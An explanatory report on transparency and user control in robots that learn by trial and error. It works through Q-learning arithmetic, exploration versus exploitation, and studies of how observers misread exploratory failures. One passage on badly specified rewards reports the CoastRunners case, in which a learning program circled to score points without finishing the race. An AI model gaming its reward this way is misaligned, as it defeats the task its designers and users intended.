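# Transparency and user control in robots that learn by trial and error

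## How robots learn by trial and error

A robot that learns by trial and error tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that scored well. The usual method is a branch of machine learning called reinforcement learning, in which the score is known as a reward. Broekens and Chetouani (2021), in *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, list walking, navigation, table tennis and industrial arm control among the skills robots have learned this way. Nobody tells the robot the right action in advance, so it has to try some actions whose results it cannot predict, and some of these go wrong.

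People near a robot that is learning by trial and error see its errors and little else. A robot that knocks over a cup while trying a new movement can look just like one with a faulty joint or one that has learned a bad habit, and someone who confuses these cases may correct or stop the robot at the wrong moment. Transparency lets people tell the cases apart, and user control lets them do something useful about what they see. Both depend on how the robot learns, and the core of that learning is a single line of arithmetic.

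### States, actions and rewards

A *state* is a description of the robot's situation. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, and a *reward* is a positive or negative number it receives afterward. The *policy* is the robot's current rule for choosing an action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward.

Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, simulated a cleaning robot in an example small enough to work through by hand. The robot moves on an eight-by-eight grid. It earns 0.5 for cleaning a patch of dirt (once per patch in each run), loses 1 for breaking a vase, and earns 1 for reaching the exit, which ends the run. With two patches of dirt, the state consists of the robot's cell and which patches it has already cleaned, which makes 64 × 4 = 256 states. We assume its actions are the moves up, down, left and right, as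 in the similar robot grid in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field.

Later rewards count for less. The cleaning robot has a discount factor of 0.95, so each further step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95. The shortest walk between opposite corners of the room takes fourteen moves, so a reward of 1 for reaching an exit at the end of that walk is worth about 0.51 at the start. This discounting makes the robot prefer short routes.

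For every action in every state, the robot keeps a *Q-value*, its estimate of the total future reward the action will bring, discounted in this way. It stores everything it learns in a table of 256 × 4 = 1,024 Q-values. In this example, they all start at zero.

Nine times in ten, the robot takes the action with the highest Q-value in its current state (*exploitation*). The tenth time, it picks an action at random to learn about actions other than the one it currently rates best (*exploration*). Without exploration, the robot would settle on the first tolerable route it found. If that route led straight to the exit, the robot would never clean the dirt in the far corner, because the table would never show that going there earns a reward.

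### What one broken vase changes

After each action the robot corrects one entry in its table. The rule is called Q-learning, and Broekens and Chetouani write it in two lines that combine into this one:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, *r* the reward and *s′* the state the robot ended up in. The term with "max" is the Q-value of the best action available in *s′*, and γ is the discount factor. The reward plus the discounted value of what follows gives a new estimate of what the action was worth. The difference between this and the old estimate is the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error. The learning rate α sets what fraction of that error the robot adds to its old estimate. For the cleaning robot, α is 0.1.

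When the robot steps onto a vase for the first time, the old Q-value is 0 and the reward is −1. If we take the value of what follows as zero, the TD error is −1 − 0 = −1. The robot adds a tenth of that to the Q-value in its table, lowering it from 0 to −0.1. When it makes the same move again, the TD error is −1 − (−0.1) = −0.9, and the Q-value falls to −0.19. After *n* broken vases, the Q-value is −(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is about −0.65 after ten and reaches −0.9 only after twenty-two.

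Learning slowly is useful because a real robot's moves do not always have the same result. In the grid example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the command "right" may move the robot right with probability 0.8 and otherwise up or down, so a sensible choice can end badly by chance. A robot with a learning rate of 1 would completely replace its estimate after every such accident.

If the other three moves from that cell still have Q-values of zero, a value of −0.1 ranks the vase move last, and the robot will not choose it when exploiting. But that value applies only to one move, from one cell, with one combination of cleaned dirt. The robot can step onto a vase in the middle of the room from four sides, in each of four dirt combinations, so the table has sixteen entries for breaking the same vase, and the first accident has corrected only one of them. The robot also ignores the table when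 it moves at random. If one move in ten is random, spread evenly over four directions, a robot that passes beside the vase will step onto it about once in forty passes, however low the Q-value is.

The effect is more pronounced when the robot already has a habit. Suppose it usually takes a corridor. Moving into the corridor has a Q-value of 0.5 because of what lies beyond, while the detour has 0.3. Somebody puts a vase in the corridor and replaces it each time it breaks. If the value of what lies beyond stays the same, the first breakage lowers the corridor's Q-value to 0.4, the second to 0.31 and the third to 0.23. When exploiting, the robot switches to the detour only after the third breakage. Anyone watching has seen it smash three vases in a row in the same spot, apparently without learning anything, although the Q-value fell every time. All three times, the robot was exploiting rather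 than exploring, since the corridor still had the higher Q-value when it chose its move.

Good results spread just as slowly. When the robot first reaches the exit, the value of the last move rises by 0.1. On the next run, the value of the move before it rises by a tenth of 0.95 × 0.1, which is 0.0095. Value spreads back from the exit by roughly one move per run, which helps explain why Hilpert and colleagues gave their robot 300 runs to learn a room of 64 cells. Larger robots use a neural network instead of a table. The network applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones, sometimes wrongly, but each correction still starts from the same kind of error.

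### Random exploration and curiosity

Picking one move in ten at random is about the crudest way to explore. The random moves never stop by themselves, so a fully trained robot that crosses the room in fourteen moves will still make at least one random move in about three crossings out of four. The robot also reaches very few new places this way. Because the moves it picks from the table lead back to its settled route, it would need six random moves in a row in the right direction to get six cells away, and the chance of that at any given moment is about one in four billion.

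In curiosity-driven exploration, the designer adds a second reward, generated inside the robot, for encountering the unfamiliar. One version counts visits to each state and gives a smaller reward at every return. Another trains a model to predict the next state and rewards the robot for prediction errors, which draws it to places where it predicts badly until it predicts them well. With either version, the robot heads for the far corner of the room deliberately. It may well head for the vase the first time too, because the vase is also unfamiliar. After a few visits, the bonus fades but the penalty of −1 remains.

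This method can fail when something in the room is inherently unpredictable, because the prediction error never shrinks and the bonus never fades. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after the example of a robot that stays in front of a television showing random images. This could happen in practice, since homes have televisions.

### Where robots practise in 2026

Most of this learning happens out of sight. Tirumala and colleagues (2026) note in *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* that in most existing systems all the learning takes place beforehand, in a simulator or from a fixed set of recorded demonstrations. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) explains that this is because current algorithms may need millions of attempts, and a crash that would be catastrophic in the real world is a harmless reset in a simulator. A newer option is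 to train a model that predicts how the world will respond and let the robot practise inside the model's predictions. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) counts this as a third route beside simulation and the real world, and warns that errors in the model pass into the policy the robot learns.

Simulators have errors of their own. In one test in *WCM* (2026), a model trained on 16,800 simulated samples never completed a pick-and-place task on the real robot, or even grasped the object. *VLA-Precision* (2026) cites this gap between simulation and reality as the reason to practise on real robots.

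Moving from the simulator to the real machine can also make a robot worse for a while. In more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a remote-controlled race car, As and colleagues saw what they call a downward spiral. The value estimates come from the simulator, so some of them are too high on the real machine. Learning pushes the policy towards the overrated actions, which lead the robot into situations that the simulator rarely produced, where its estimates are even less accurate. The researchers countered this by keeping the simulated experience in the training mix and changing the policy more slowly than the value estimates. Without these measures, a new robot could get worse in its first hours with an owner even if none of its parts were faulty.

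Much of the current practice on real robots involves vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. These models first learn from large collections of demonstrations. Their makers usually deploy them without further training, so they keep making the same mistakes. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes FIND, a system that lets such a model keep practising. FIND runs a robot arm at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree. The arm practises eight tasks, arranged in pairs so that each task undoes the other: putting a cube into the bowl or taking it out, stacking or unstacking the cubes, opening or closing the drawer, and hanging the mug on the tree or taking it off.

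Somebody normally has to put everything back after a failed attempt. The pairing avoids this because FIND treats whatever the last attempt left on the table as the starting point for the next one. A separate vision-language model, which processes images and text, identifies which tasks are possible given what is on the table. After each attempt, it compares photographs taken before and after and scores the attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. The robot receives this score as its reward, so a mug that misses its hook by a centimetre earns the same reward as one that falls on the floor.

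FIND favours tasks at which the arm has recently done badly. A task's weight is one minus its success rate over the last twenty attempts, with a small minimum so that mastered tasks still come up. If there are two tasks, with success rates of 90% and 40%, their weights are 0.1 and 0.6, so the arm practises the weaker task six times out of seven. Someone watching would see it fail in about 53% of attempts, against 35% if it divided its time evenly, so a good practice schedule can make the arm look less competent than it is.

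The arm explores much more cautiously than the cleaning robot does with its random moves, trying variations on movements that already partly work. The original model stays frozen, and a small second network learns limited corrections to its movements, starting from zero. The arm carries out a correction only when the learned value estimate is higher for the corrected movement than for the original.

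Over five separate runs, the average success rate as judged by people rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run, the arm made 456 attempts and people had to restore the scene 30 times: 21 times because an object had landed in an awkward position, 7 because objects were hard to separate, and 2 because something had moved out of reach. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. The higher success rate is real progress for six hours of largely unattended practice, but failing 28% of the time would be hard to live with in a kitchen. The set-up also suits the method, which Fang and colleagues say needs a model that can already attempt the tasks, and tasks whose end states lead on to other tasks. Some actions, such as breaking a vase, have no task that reverses them.

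Robots have long been able to practice on real hardware, but it takes many hours of robot time. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes an earlier system, QT-Opt, in which seven arms made over 580,000 grasp attempts in roughly 800 robot-hours. It could run at that scale because dropping the object back into the bin reset the scene. Groups of robots now share the work. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran sixteen two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. They trained one shared policy on the robots' attempts and occasional human interventions, and it reached an average success rate of 95%. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) pooled the attempts of 96 robots and raised success at packaging phones from 79.2% to 98.3%. Where some attempts had failed, the policy learned to imitate what the robots had done at comparable moments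 in successful ones. In other systems, such as ASPIRE, a language-model agent revises the robot's skills using feedback from each attempt.

### Why let a robot learn after it has left the factory

Engineers can simplify a production line until the robot on it rarely meets a surprise, but homes are harder to simplify. Robot vacuum cleaners, for example, cannot adapt, so when one has trouble in a corner, its owner has to find out why and rearrange the room. A more capable robot will meet more situations that its designers did not foresee, and it will fail in some of them. A household should at least be able to expect the robot not to keep repeating the same failure, but a robot with a fixed policy cannot learn to avoid it.

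Broekens and Chetouani make the same argument from the designer's side: tasks and settings vary too much to program every behaviour in advance. Wang and colleagues add that homes and shops keep producing new objects, new preferences and rare failures that no fixed collection of demonstrations covers. A bigger collection would be hard to build, As and colleagues point out, because robotics has no equivalent of the internet's supply of text, and good recordings from real robots cost orders of magnitude more.

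These arguments show that a robot should keep learning after deployment, but not quite that it should experiment in somebody's kitchen. A manufacturer could collect the robot's failures, train a better policy elsewhere and send it back. *F4R* (2026) does something close to this. It rebuilds each real failure as a simulated tabletop scene, trains the policy there and returns it to the robot. Success across four tasks reached 93.75% in conditions like those in training and 90% in unfamiliar ones. The approach is weaker where the reconstruction leaves something out. Fang and colleagues report that camera angle, calibration, contact between objects and workspace layout can all cause problems for a pretrained model, and several of these differ from room to room. If a robot struggles because a particular drawer sticks, practising on that drawer is the most direct solution, and the drawer's owners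 will be there while the robot practises.

### Transparency, user control and the people concerned

Transparency is the degree to which a given person can tell what the robot is doing, why, and what state its learning is in. The last of these applies only to machines that learn. Broekens and Chetouani want a teacher to have intuitive access to the current state of the robot's learning process, and *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (2023) proposes to provide this by explaining the robot's decisions and exposing its internal state. Transparency also depends on who is looking, since a printout of the cleaning robot's 1,024 Q-values gives an engineer everything the robot has learned but is only a sheet of numbers to a visitor. Watching the robot doesn't always show why it acts, either. *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with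 a Human Teacher* (2020) treats errors and exploration as intrinsic to reinforcement learning, and Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens trace the lack of transparency to the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. If the cleaning robot turns left in a certain cell on nine visits and right on the tenth, an observer can't tell from the turn itself that it was an experiment.

User control is a person's ability to stop, correct, guide or limit the robot with the effect they intend. That effect can be hard to achieve. For example, a button that halts the arm may give the person no control over what the robot learns from the episode. A person's sense of control is a separate matter. *Unveiling the Learning Curve* describes an experiment by Hirschmanner and colleagues in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, learned the names of objects and actions. To make the learning easier to follow, they tried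 having the robot point and gaze to show what it knew, and displaying its vocabulary on its tablet. They found no significant gain in transparency, but users reported a stronger sense of control the more they interacted with the robot. These ratings cannot establish whether users actually had more control.

How much transparency or control is enough depends on the person's role. A bystander, such as a guest or a child, has no training and needs to know within perhaps two seconds whether to keep clear. A user lives or works with the robot and has to decide whether to let it carry on. A teacher deliberately gives it rewards, demonstrations or corrections, often with no knowledge of machine learning, and wants to know whether the last lesson had any effect. An engineer can open the table or the network and look for the reason behind a value. An accident investigator has to find out what the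 policy was at the time of the accident, though it may have changed many times since. The same person can have more than one of these roles. For example, the owner of the cleaning robot is a user on most days but becomes a teacher when scolding it about the vase.

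## Why an exploratory failure looks like a malfunction

Suppose the cleaning robot drives into a vase while its owner is watching. This may be an *exploratory failure*, an unwanted result of an action that the robot took to learn. To find out, an engineer would have to recreate the situation just before the collision, switch exploration off, and let the robot choose its move only by the task reward it expects. The engineer would also have to leave out any curiosity bonus, which alone could give the move into the vase the highest rating. If the robot then avoids the vase, the failure was exploratory, but if it hits the vase again, something else is wrong.

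Existing robotics terms for failure mostly describe machines in which something has gone wrong. Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a chain in which a *fault* puts the system into a bad state (an *error*), which can lead to a *failure*, a departure from correct behaviour. In an example from *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot*, an overexposed camera image is the fault, the robot's inability to detect a white glue bottle is the error, and the bottle's absence from the robot's record of objects is the failure.

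In an exploratory failure, such as a robot breaking a vase while it explores, the sensors, motors and software all work as their designers intended. Honig and Oron-Gilad divide failures into technical ones and ones that arise from uncertainty about the surroundings, other machines or people. A collision during exploration might loosely fit the second category, but the robot made the move because it was uncertain.

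The same collision can have at least five other causes, and the owner should respond differently to each:

| Cause | What happened inside the robot | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | It expected more task reward from another move, but tried this one to learn | Let it carry on if a broken vase is an acceptable price; otherwise move the vase |
| Hardware fault | It chose to pass the vase, but a worn wheel pulled it sideways | Stop it and get the wheel repaired |
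| Perception error | Glare hid the vase, so it chose a move that would have suited an empty floor | Stop it and fix the lighting or clean the lens |
| Exploitation of a bad policy | It saw the vase and still rated this move highest, because its estimates are wrong | Correct it |
| Badly specified reward | Its estimates are right, but the reward makes breaking the vase worthwhile | Stop it and ask the maker to change the reward |
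| Forgetting | It used to avoid the vase, but later training overwrote what it had learned | Restore an earlier policy or let it practise this room again |

The wrong response can make matters worse. If the owner scolds a robot with a worn wheel, and the robot treats the scolding as a negative reward, it lowers its rating of a good move. Even without the scolding, the robot may learn to steer wide to compensate for the wheel, and that habit will be wrong once somebody replaces the wheel.

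If the reward is badly specified, practice strengthens the unwanted behaviour. If the designer had forgotten the penalty for breaking vases, the cleaning robot would learn to drive straight through any vase on its shortest route. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a real case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which a learning program never finished the course because it had learned to score highly by crashing round in circles.

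Forgetting is mainly a problem for robots that use a neural network, because a correction for one situation also changes numbers the robot relies on in other situations.

Honig and Oron-Gilad report that the link between symptom and cause is often unclear even to trained roboticists. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) classified each failed attempt by the earliest error that led to it, using replays of synchronized logs and videos from several angles, while the owner of the vase has no log and only one angle of view.

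### The robot in the bedroom

Broekens and Chetouani argue that an observer of a learning robot faces a problem that more careful watching will not solve. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An exploring robot will sometimes do something very ineffective. This is fine, as long as the user knows that the robot has a better option on record.
2. A robot that does the same thing because it is exploiting a bad model needs correction.
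3. An observer cannot see which of the two is happening.
4. So the observer cannot tell whether to correct the robot.

Their example is a humanoid robot that its owner has just unpacked. It is learning where things are in the house and how to fetch and carry. The owner sees it moving around the bedroom, apparently at random, assumes it is lost, and leads it back to the living room. The robot returns to the bedroom and carries on. The owner calls the dealer, who explains that the robot is exploring and that this is normal. But the owner still doesn't know how long this will last, or whether the robot will really be lost the next time.

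Broekens and Chetouani then tell the story from the robot's side. The robot is in a curiosity-driven mode and has already reduced its uncertainty about the living room, so it has moved on to the bedroom, where it has more to learn. By leading it away, the owner interrupts the learning. (In another version, the robot's emotional expressions make this clear to the owner.)

Exploration is acceptable only within limits. Wandering around a bedroom is usually harmless, but a robot may break a vase that costs money to replace. Exploration itself can also fail, as when a curiosity-driven robot gets stuck in front of a noisy television and somebody has to lead it away.

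The premise about correction is too strong for a robot that is still learning. The robot in the corridor example broke three vases and then switched to the detour without help. A correction would have saved some vases, but the robot did not need one to learn. It would need one if it would never find the better option by itself, or if the owner could not wait that long.

The premise that an observer cannot see the difference is the one that carries the argument, and simple arithmetic can test it.

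### What repeated passes reveal

The cleaning robot picks one of its four moves at random a tenth of the time, so it makes any given move at random with probability 0.1 / 4 = 0.025. If its policy is good, it will choose to drive into the vase only at random. If its policy is bad and rates that move highest, it makes the move with probability 0.9 + 0.025 = 0.925. A collision is therefore 37 times as likely with the bad policy.

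So even one collision is strong evidence of a bad policy, although the movement itself doesn't show why the robot made it. The owner's conclusion should also depend on how common bad policies are. Suppose only one robot in a hundred has a bad policy at this spot. One collision then raises the probability of a bad policy from 1% to 27%. A second collision on the next pass raises it to 93%, while a safe second pass lowers it to about 3%.

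The fewer random moves a robot makes, the faster an observer can infer what it is able to do. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (2023) models an ideal observer who has to find out whether a robot can help reach either of two goals or can only move left. This observer needs only one step if the two types of robot would act differently in that step.

The obvious drawback of the method is that it breaks vases. It also assumes that the policy stays the same from one pass to the next. In the corridor example, the chance of three random collisions in a row is about 1 in 64,000, so after the third the owner could be almost certain that the policy was bad. But the robot changed its route after that collision, so the owner would be judging a policy it no longer followed.

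Repetition is still a useful warning sign. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, tested four policies on a cheap robot arm over 320 attempts. The policies had been trained on human demonstrations and were not learning by trial and error during the tests. For each policy, more than 90% of the failed attempts included a loop in which the arm repeated its actions without making progress.

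### When watching longer does not help

A robot can also repeat itself because it is exploring. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) point out in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* that curiosity methods build exploration into the same policy that the robot exploits. Suppose a curious robot rates the vase move highest because of its curiosity bonus, and also makes a tenth of its moves at random. It will drive into the vase with probability 0.925, the same as a robot with a bad policy. The ratio of 37 therefore falls to 1, and while the bonus lasts, further collisions won't help the owner tell which kind of robot it is. The same problem arises with the bedroom robot. Random moves were unlikely to take it straight back to the bedroom, but a curious robot or one with a bad policy might well have gone there.

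An observer could wait for the bonus to fade, but a bad policy may also improve in the meantime, and some bonuses never fade. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes these persistent bonuses to curiosity methods that treat pure noise as learnable. In an experiment in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), half of a simulated grid was predictable and half was noisy. An agent that followed its prediction errors made 11.2% of its visits to the predictable half early in training, and essentially none by step 15,000. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), a novelty-seeking agent spent roughly two to four times as long in a room with a noisy television as an agent trained by another method, even after it had found its goal. An owner who had learned to leave exploring robots alone would be wrong to do so with either of these agents.

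Random exploration can be repetitive too. Dabney and colleagues' method picks a random action and repeats it for a random number of steps, which takes the robot further from its usual route. The robot could push against a vase five times because of one random choice. Someone who counted these as five independent mistakes would be far too confident that the policy was bad.

The owner also needs to know how often the robot explores for this calculation. Designers often start with a high exploration rate and lower it during training. If nine moves in ten are random, a robot with a good policy chooses the vase move on 22.5% of passes and one with a bad policy on 32.5%. The probability of three collisions in ten passes is then 23% with the good policy and 26% with the bad one, so the owner learns almost nothing from them. Over hundreds of passes, the owner could tell which policy the robot has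 even without knowing the rate, because the robot makes its preferred move more than a quarter of the time and any other move less than a quarter, but the policy is unlikely to stay the same for that long.

Someone who knows the learning method can infer a surprising amount from a learner's behaviour. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studies an observer who sees which options a learner chooses but not the rewards it receives. For suitable learning methods, the observer can use the pattern of choices over time to estimate how much worse the rejected options are, because a learner gives up on a very bad option sooner than on a mediocre one. The error in this estimate shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of tries, so halving it takes at least four times as many tries. The approach fails completely for a learner that explores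 at random for a fixed period and then commits to the best option, because the timing of its choices doesn't depend on how bad the other options were.

An observer who assumes nothing about how the robot chooses its actions cannot tell from its behaviour what reward it is pursuing. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any behaviour is compatible with any reward if the observer allows for a strange enough way of pursuing it. A robot that breaks vases could be competently trying to break them or incompetently trying to save them. They argue that preferring the simpler explanation does not help, because two explanations with opposite rewards can be about equally simple. Their paper is about inferring human preferences, but the mathematics also applies to robots. In practice, the owner assumes that the designers wanted the vases to survive. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it misleads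 the owner when the designers have specified the reward badly.

Changing the conditions can help distinguish exploration from malfunction when observation alone cannot. Biologists faced a similar problem with rats, which occasionally choose wrongly even when the correct answer is obvious. They traditionally blamed these lapses on inattention or slips of movement. In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* (Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues, 2021), 17 rats judged whether a series of flashes, clicks or both was fast or slow. They lapsed on 17% of trials with flashes, 21% with clicks and 6% with both, which a constant rate of slips could not explain. When the researchers changed the reward for one answer, only the lapses associated with that answer changed, as their exploration model had predicted. *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* found that monkeys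 learned most in the sessions where they lapsed most, the opposite of what fatigue should produce.

The rats' lapse rates came from 347,537 trials, more than any household could run with a robot. An engineer can test a robot much more quickly by switching off its exploration, but only if the manufacturer provides a way to do it.

Broekens and Chetouani are therefore right that a single action does not reveal its cause, although it can shift the odds a great deal. Their claim is too strong when an observer watches several passes by a robot that explores at random at a low, known rate. It holds up much better for curious robots and for observers who don't know how the robot explores, as most owners don't. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) found that some people guess that a robot is exploring, but they could still be wrong about whether exploration explains the incident with the vase.

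### Who decides that the robot has failed

This report has so far assumed that a broken vase is a failure. In *Designing with Fallibility*, a critical review of research on robot failures, Muravyov and Cila (2026) object to treating failure as self-evident. They argue that designers usually decide what counts as a failure, while users appear mainly as sources of data. They cite a study of failure severity that excluded four participants because the researchers could not be sure those participants had noticed the staged failure. Conversely, when Starship put delivery robots on US university campuses, students petitioned against them and used them in pranks, although the robots had not failed in any technical sense.

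People's judgements also depend on the task they have in mind. *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) describes a preliminary study that asked people to keep a robot from falling off a table. Participants considered robots less competent if they were more likely to fall, probably because they assumed that a robot was supposed to stay on the table. In *Helping or watching it happen* (Stedtler, Harrison and Fantasia, 2026), a humanoid robot called Epi sometimes waited 4 or 10 seconds before placing its ball in a game of tic-tac-toe. The researchers had introduced these delays on purpose, but a player could easily mistake them for a breakdown.

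This objection affects only one part of the definition of an exploratory failure, the requirement that the result be unwanted, which depends on the person. The manufacturer may see the collision as useful training data even though it broke the owner's vase. Whether the robot made a move in order to learn is a fact about its software, and the engineer's test gives the same answer whoever asks for it.

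The difference matters for the advice to let an exploring robot carry on. Muravyov and Cila observe that researchers often expect users to be patient and to understand that robots are "still learning", and that much of the resulting work falls to carers, parents and teachers. A manufacturer could use an accurate explanation of exploration to shift the work of training onto its customers. Muravyov and Cila also argue that some failures show that a robot is unsuitable for a place or a task, rather than that it needs improvement. An owner who learns that a collision was exploratory knows that the robot needs no repair, but can still reasonably decide that it should not practise in a room full of fragile objects.

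## What people conclude when they watch a robot fail as it learns

Few researchers have asked people directly what they think is going on inside a learning robot. *Can you see how I learn?* is the fullest attempt, and reports two studies of people who could watch a simulated learner but not intervene. The researchers began by interviewing nine people, five of them students who had met reinforcement learning before and four with no background in it. The participants watched a small figure learn to cross a frozen lake without falling through the ice, and said aloud what they thought about its learning. The figure used the same kind of Q-learning as the cleaning robot.

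The interviews produced 264 statements, and 127 of them fell into four themes: how the figure made decisions (50), what it knew (36), what its goals were (23) and how it learned (18). Learning was the least common of these themes, although the researchers had told participants to talk about the learning process. One participant inferred that the figure wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety.

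The figure looked like an elf, and the interviewer asked what was going on in its "brain", so the set-up may have encouraged people to treat it as a person. For the larger study, the researchers replaced the elf with a cone-shaped cleaning robot and added a robot arm that learned to push a box of medication across a table towards a patient. Thirty-four people watched three clips of each robot online, from early, middle and late in its training. After each clip they estimated how much of the task the robot had learned, as a percentage, and answered an open question on each theme. Thirty-four people, six clips and four questions make 816 answers, which the researchers broke down into 1,105 statements. The main categories were:

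| Theme | What observers inferred (number of statements) |
|---|---|
| Goals | Achieving a task result (276); doing the task well (55); learning about the surroundings (13); no goal (4) |
| Knowledge | The surroundings (89); what the task requires (86); how to do it (78); too little knowledge (43) |
| Decision making | Weighing expected results (90); past experience (65); undirected or trial and error (49); no decisions (28) |
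| Learning mechanisms | Feedback (81); exploring (59); reasoning (27); no learning (12) |

The questionnaire named the four themes, so it cannot show that people would think in these terms unprompted. The interviews are better evidence for that, although more than half of what people said in them fell outside the themes.

When asked what the robot wanted, observers said 276 times that it was after some task result, such as finding the dirt or moving the box, and only 13 times that it was trying to learn about its surroundings. Someone who assumes that every move is an attempt at the task will count an exploratory move as a failure. Yet observers also said 59 times that the robot learned by exploring, so many of them evidently understood exploration but seldom thought of it as the robot's goal. They had also read a short introduction to reinforcement learning before the first clip, which a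 guest in the cleaning robot's house would not have done.

Observers also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how relevant each theme was to the robot's learning. The ratings were above the neutral point of 4 at all three stages of training and tended to rise from early to late. People apparently found it easier to see goals, knowledge and learning in a robot that already behaved competently.

### Three misreadings

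Hilpert and colleagues later reread these answers for *Grounding Insight*, together with 204 answers about how the observers would have helped the robot. They found three recurring misreadings:

- **Exploration taken for randomness or no learning.** One observer wrote that the robot was "not learning here at all".
- **Gradual improvement overlooked.** One observer credited the robot with gaining knowledge over its attempts, then decided that the knowledge had vanished when it made an error on the third. Another put a success down to an accidental movement.
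- **Subgoals thought wrongly ranked.** One observer thought that avoiding furniture was clearly a primary goal, but that the robot got stuck when furniture was in the way.

Some of these remarks are more accurate than the label "misreading" suggests. If all of a robot's Q-values start at zero, it does reach the exit by accident the first time, though an observer would be wrong to conclude that it learned nothing from the accident. Another observer said the robot was "just kinda doing stuff until something works", which is a fair description of trial and error. Knowledge could also vanish in the robot arm, because its neural network can forget, but this is much less plausible in the cleaning robot, which uses a table.

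The claim that observers mistake exploration for randomness has a similar problem. Robots like the cleaning robot usually explore by moving at random, so an observer who calls some of the moves random may be right. The observer's only mistake would be to assume that a robot moving at random cannot be learning. The clips also may not have shown any exploration. They replayed policies that the researchers had saved during training, and a saved policy can run with or without its random moves. If the policies ran without them, every odd turn in a clip was the robot's best choice at that stage of training.

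Hilpert and colleagues give no figures for how common the misreadings were. The strongest one, that the robot was not learning, appears to have been rare. The table lists only 12 such statements, about 7% of those in the four learning categories. Milder misreadings are harder to count because the researchers put "mostly moves at random" and "trial and error" in the same category. They also relied on their own judgement to sort the statements, and they recommend that future studies check whether different coders agree.

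The misreadings seem to conflict with another result from the same 34 people. On average, their estimates of how much the robot had learned rose steadily and closely followed its actual progress. They also noticed that the cleaning robot was ahead early on and that the arm overtook it later.

The researchers measured actual progress by the reward the robots collected, which depends on how well a robot performs, and observers could see that. The close match therefore shows that people can tell how well a robot is doing. The misreadings concern changes inside the robot that have not yet altered its behaviour. Someone grading the robot in the corridor example would have given it the same low mark after each of its three broken vases, although the Q-value for the choice that broke them fell every time. Hilpert and colleagues conclude that observers seem to equate visible success with learning.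 They tested their Insight signal, which tracks the size of recent TD errors, in a simulation of the cleaning robot. The signal peaked strongly in the first 2,400 steps, before the robot was collecting rewards any faster.

Individual errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. The clips also made progress unusually easy to see. The cleaning robot trained for 10,000 runs, and the researchers saved its policy every 500 runs, so the 94-second video shows about twenty runs of just under five seconds each, with 500 runs of practice between one and the next. At the same speed, an owner watching at home would need about 40 minutes to see as much change as the video shows from one run to the next, and about 13 hours to see the whole of the training. Somebody who watches for ten minutes may see no improvement.

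Observers also differ in what they compare the robot with. *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) analyses how the same 34 people would have helped the robot. Some judged it against the task and complained that it failed even to touch the box. Others compared it with its earlier attempts and noted that its aim had improved. People watching the same clip can therefore disagree about whether the robot is making progress, and would then teach it differently.

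### A curious robot that leaves its task

People can think less of a robot for exploring, even when nothing goes wrong. In *Human Perceptions of a Curious Robot that Performs Off-Task Actions* (2020), Walker, Weatherwax and colleagues showed 264 people videos of Kuri, a small wheeled robot, in three online experiments. In each video, a person at a table asks Kuri to check one of eight numbered boxes. Kuri drives to the box, looks in, and comes back to report what is inside. In some versions, it also looks into a box nobody asked about.

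The researchers based these detours on a simple reward model. The robot receives a bonus for checking a box whose contents it does not know, a reward for delivering the answer, and a small penalty for every step. If the delivery reward is much larger than the bonus, the robot goes straight to the requested box and back. If the two are nearly equal, it may make detours, and if the bonus is larger, it checks every box before answering. The researchers staged Kuri's behaviour in the videos to control the timing and route, so the robot was not actually learning in them.

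In the first experiment, 72 people rated the robot's competence and curiosity on five-point scales. The robot that went straight to the requested box scored 4.30 for competence and 3.10 for curiosity. The three versions that made a detour to check an extra box scored between 3.46 and 3.67 for competence and between 3.59 and 3.76 for curiosity. Neither the distance to the extra box nor the order in which the robot checked the two boxes made a reliable difference.

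Some viewers said the robot was distracted, and others thought it had made an error. Because of the detour, one was no longer sure whether the robot was reporting the contents of the right box, even though its answer was correct.

These ratings cast doubt on the idea that people will accept exploration once they recognise it. Broekens and Chetouani argued that ineffective exploration is fine as long as the user knows that the robot has a better option. Walker and colleagues' viewers recognised the robot's curiosity but still rated the robot lower. Their judgement may have been fair, since the person in the video had asked for one box and the robot took longer than it needed to.

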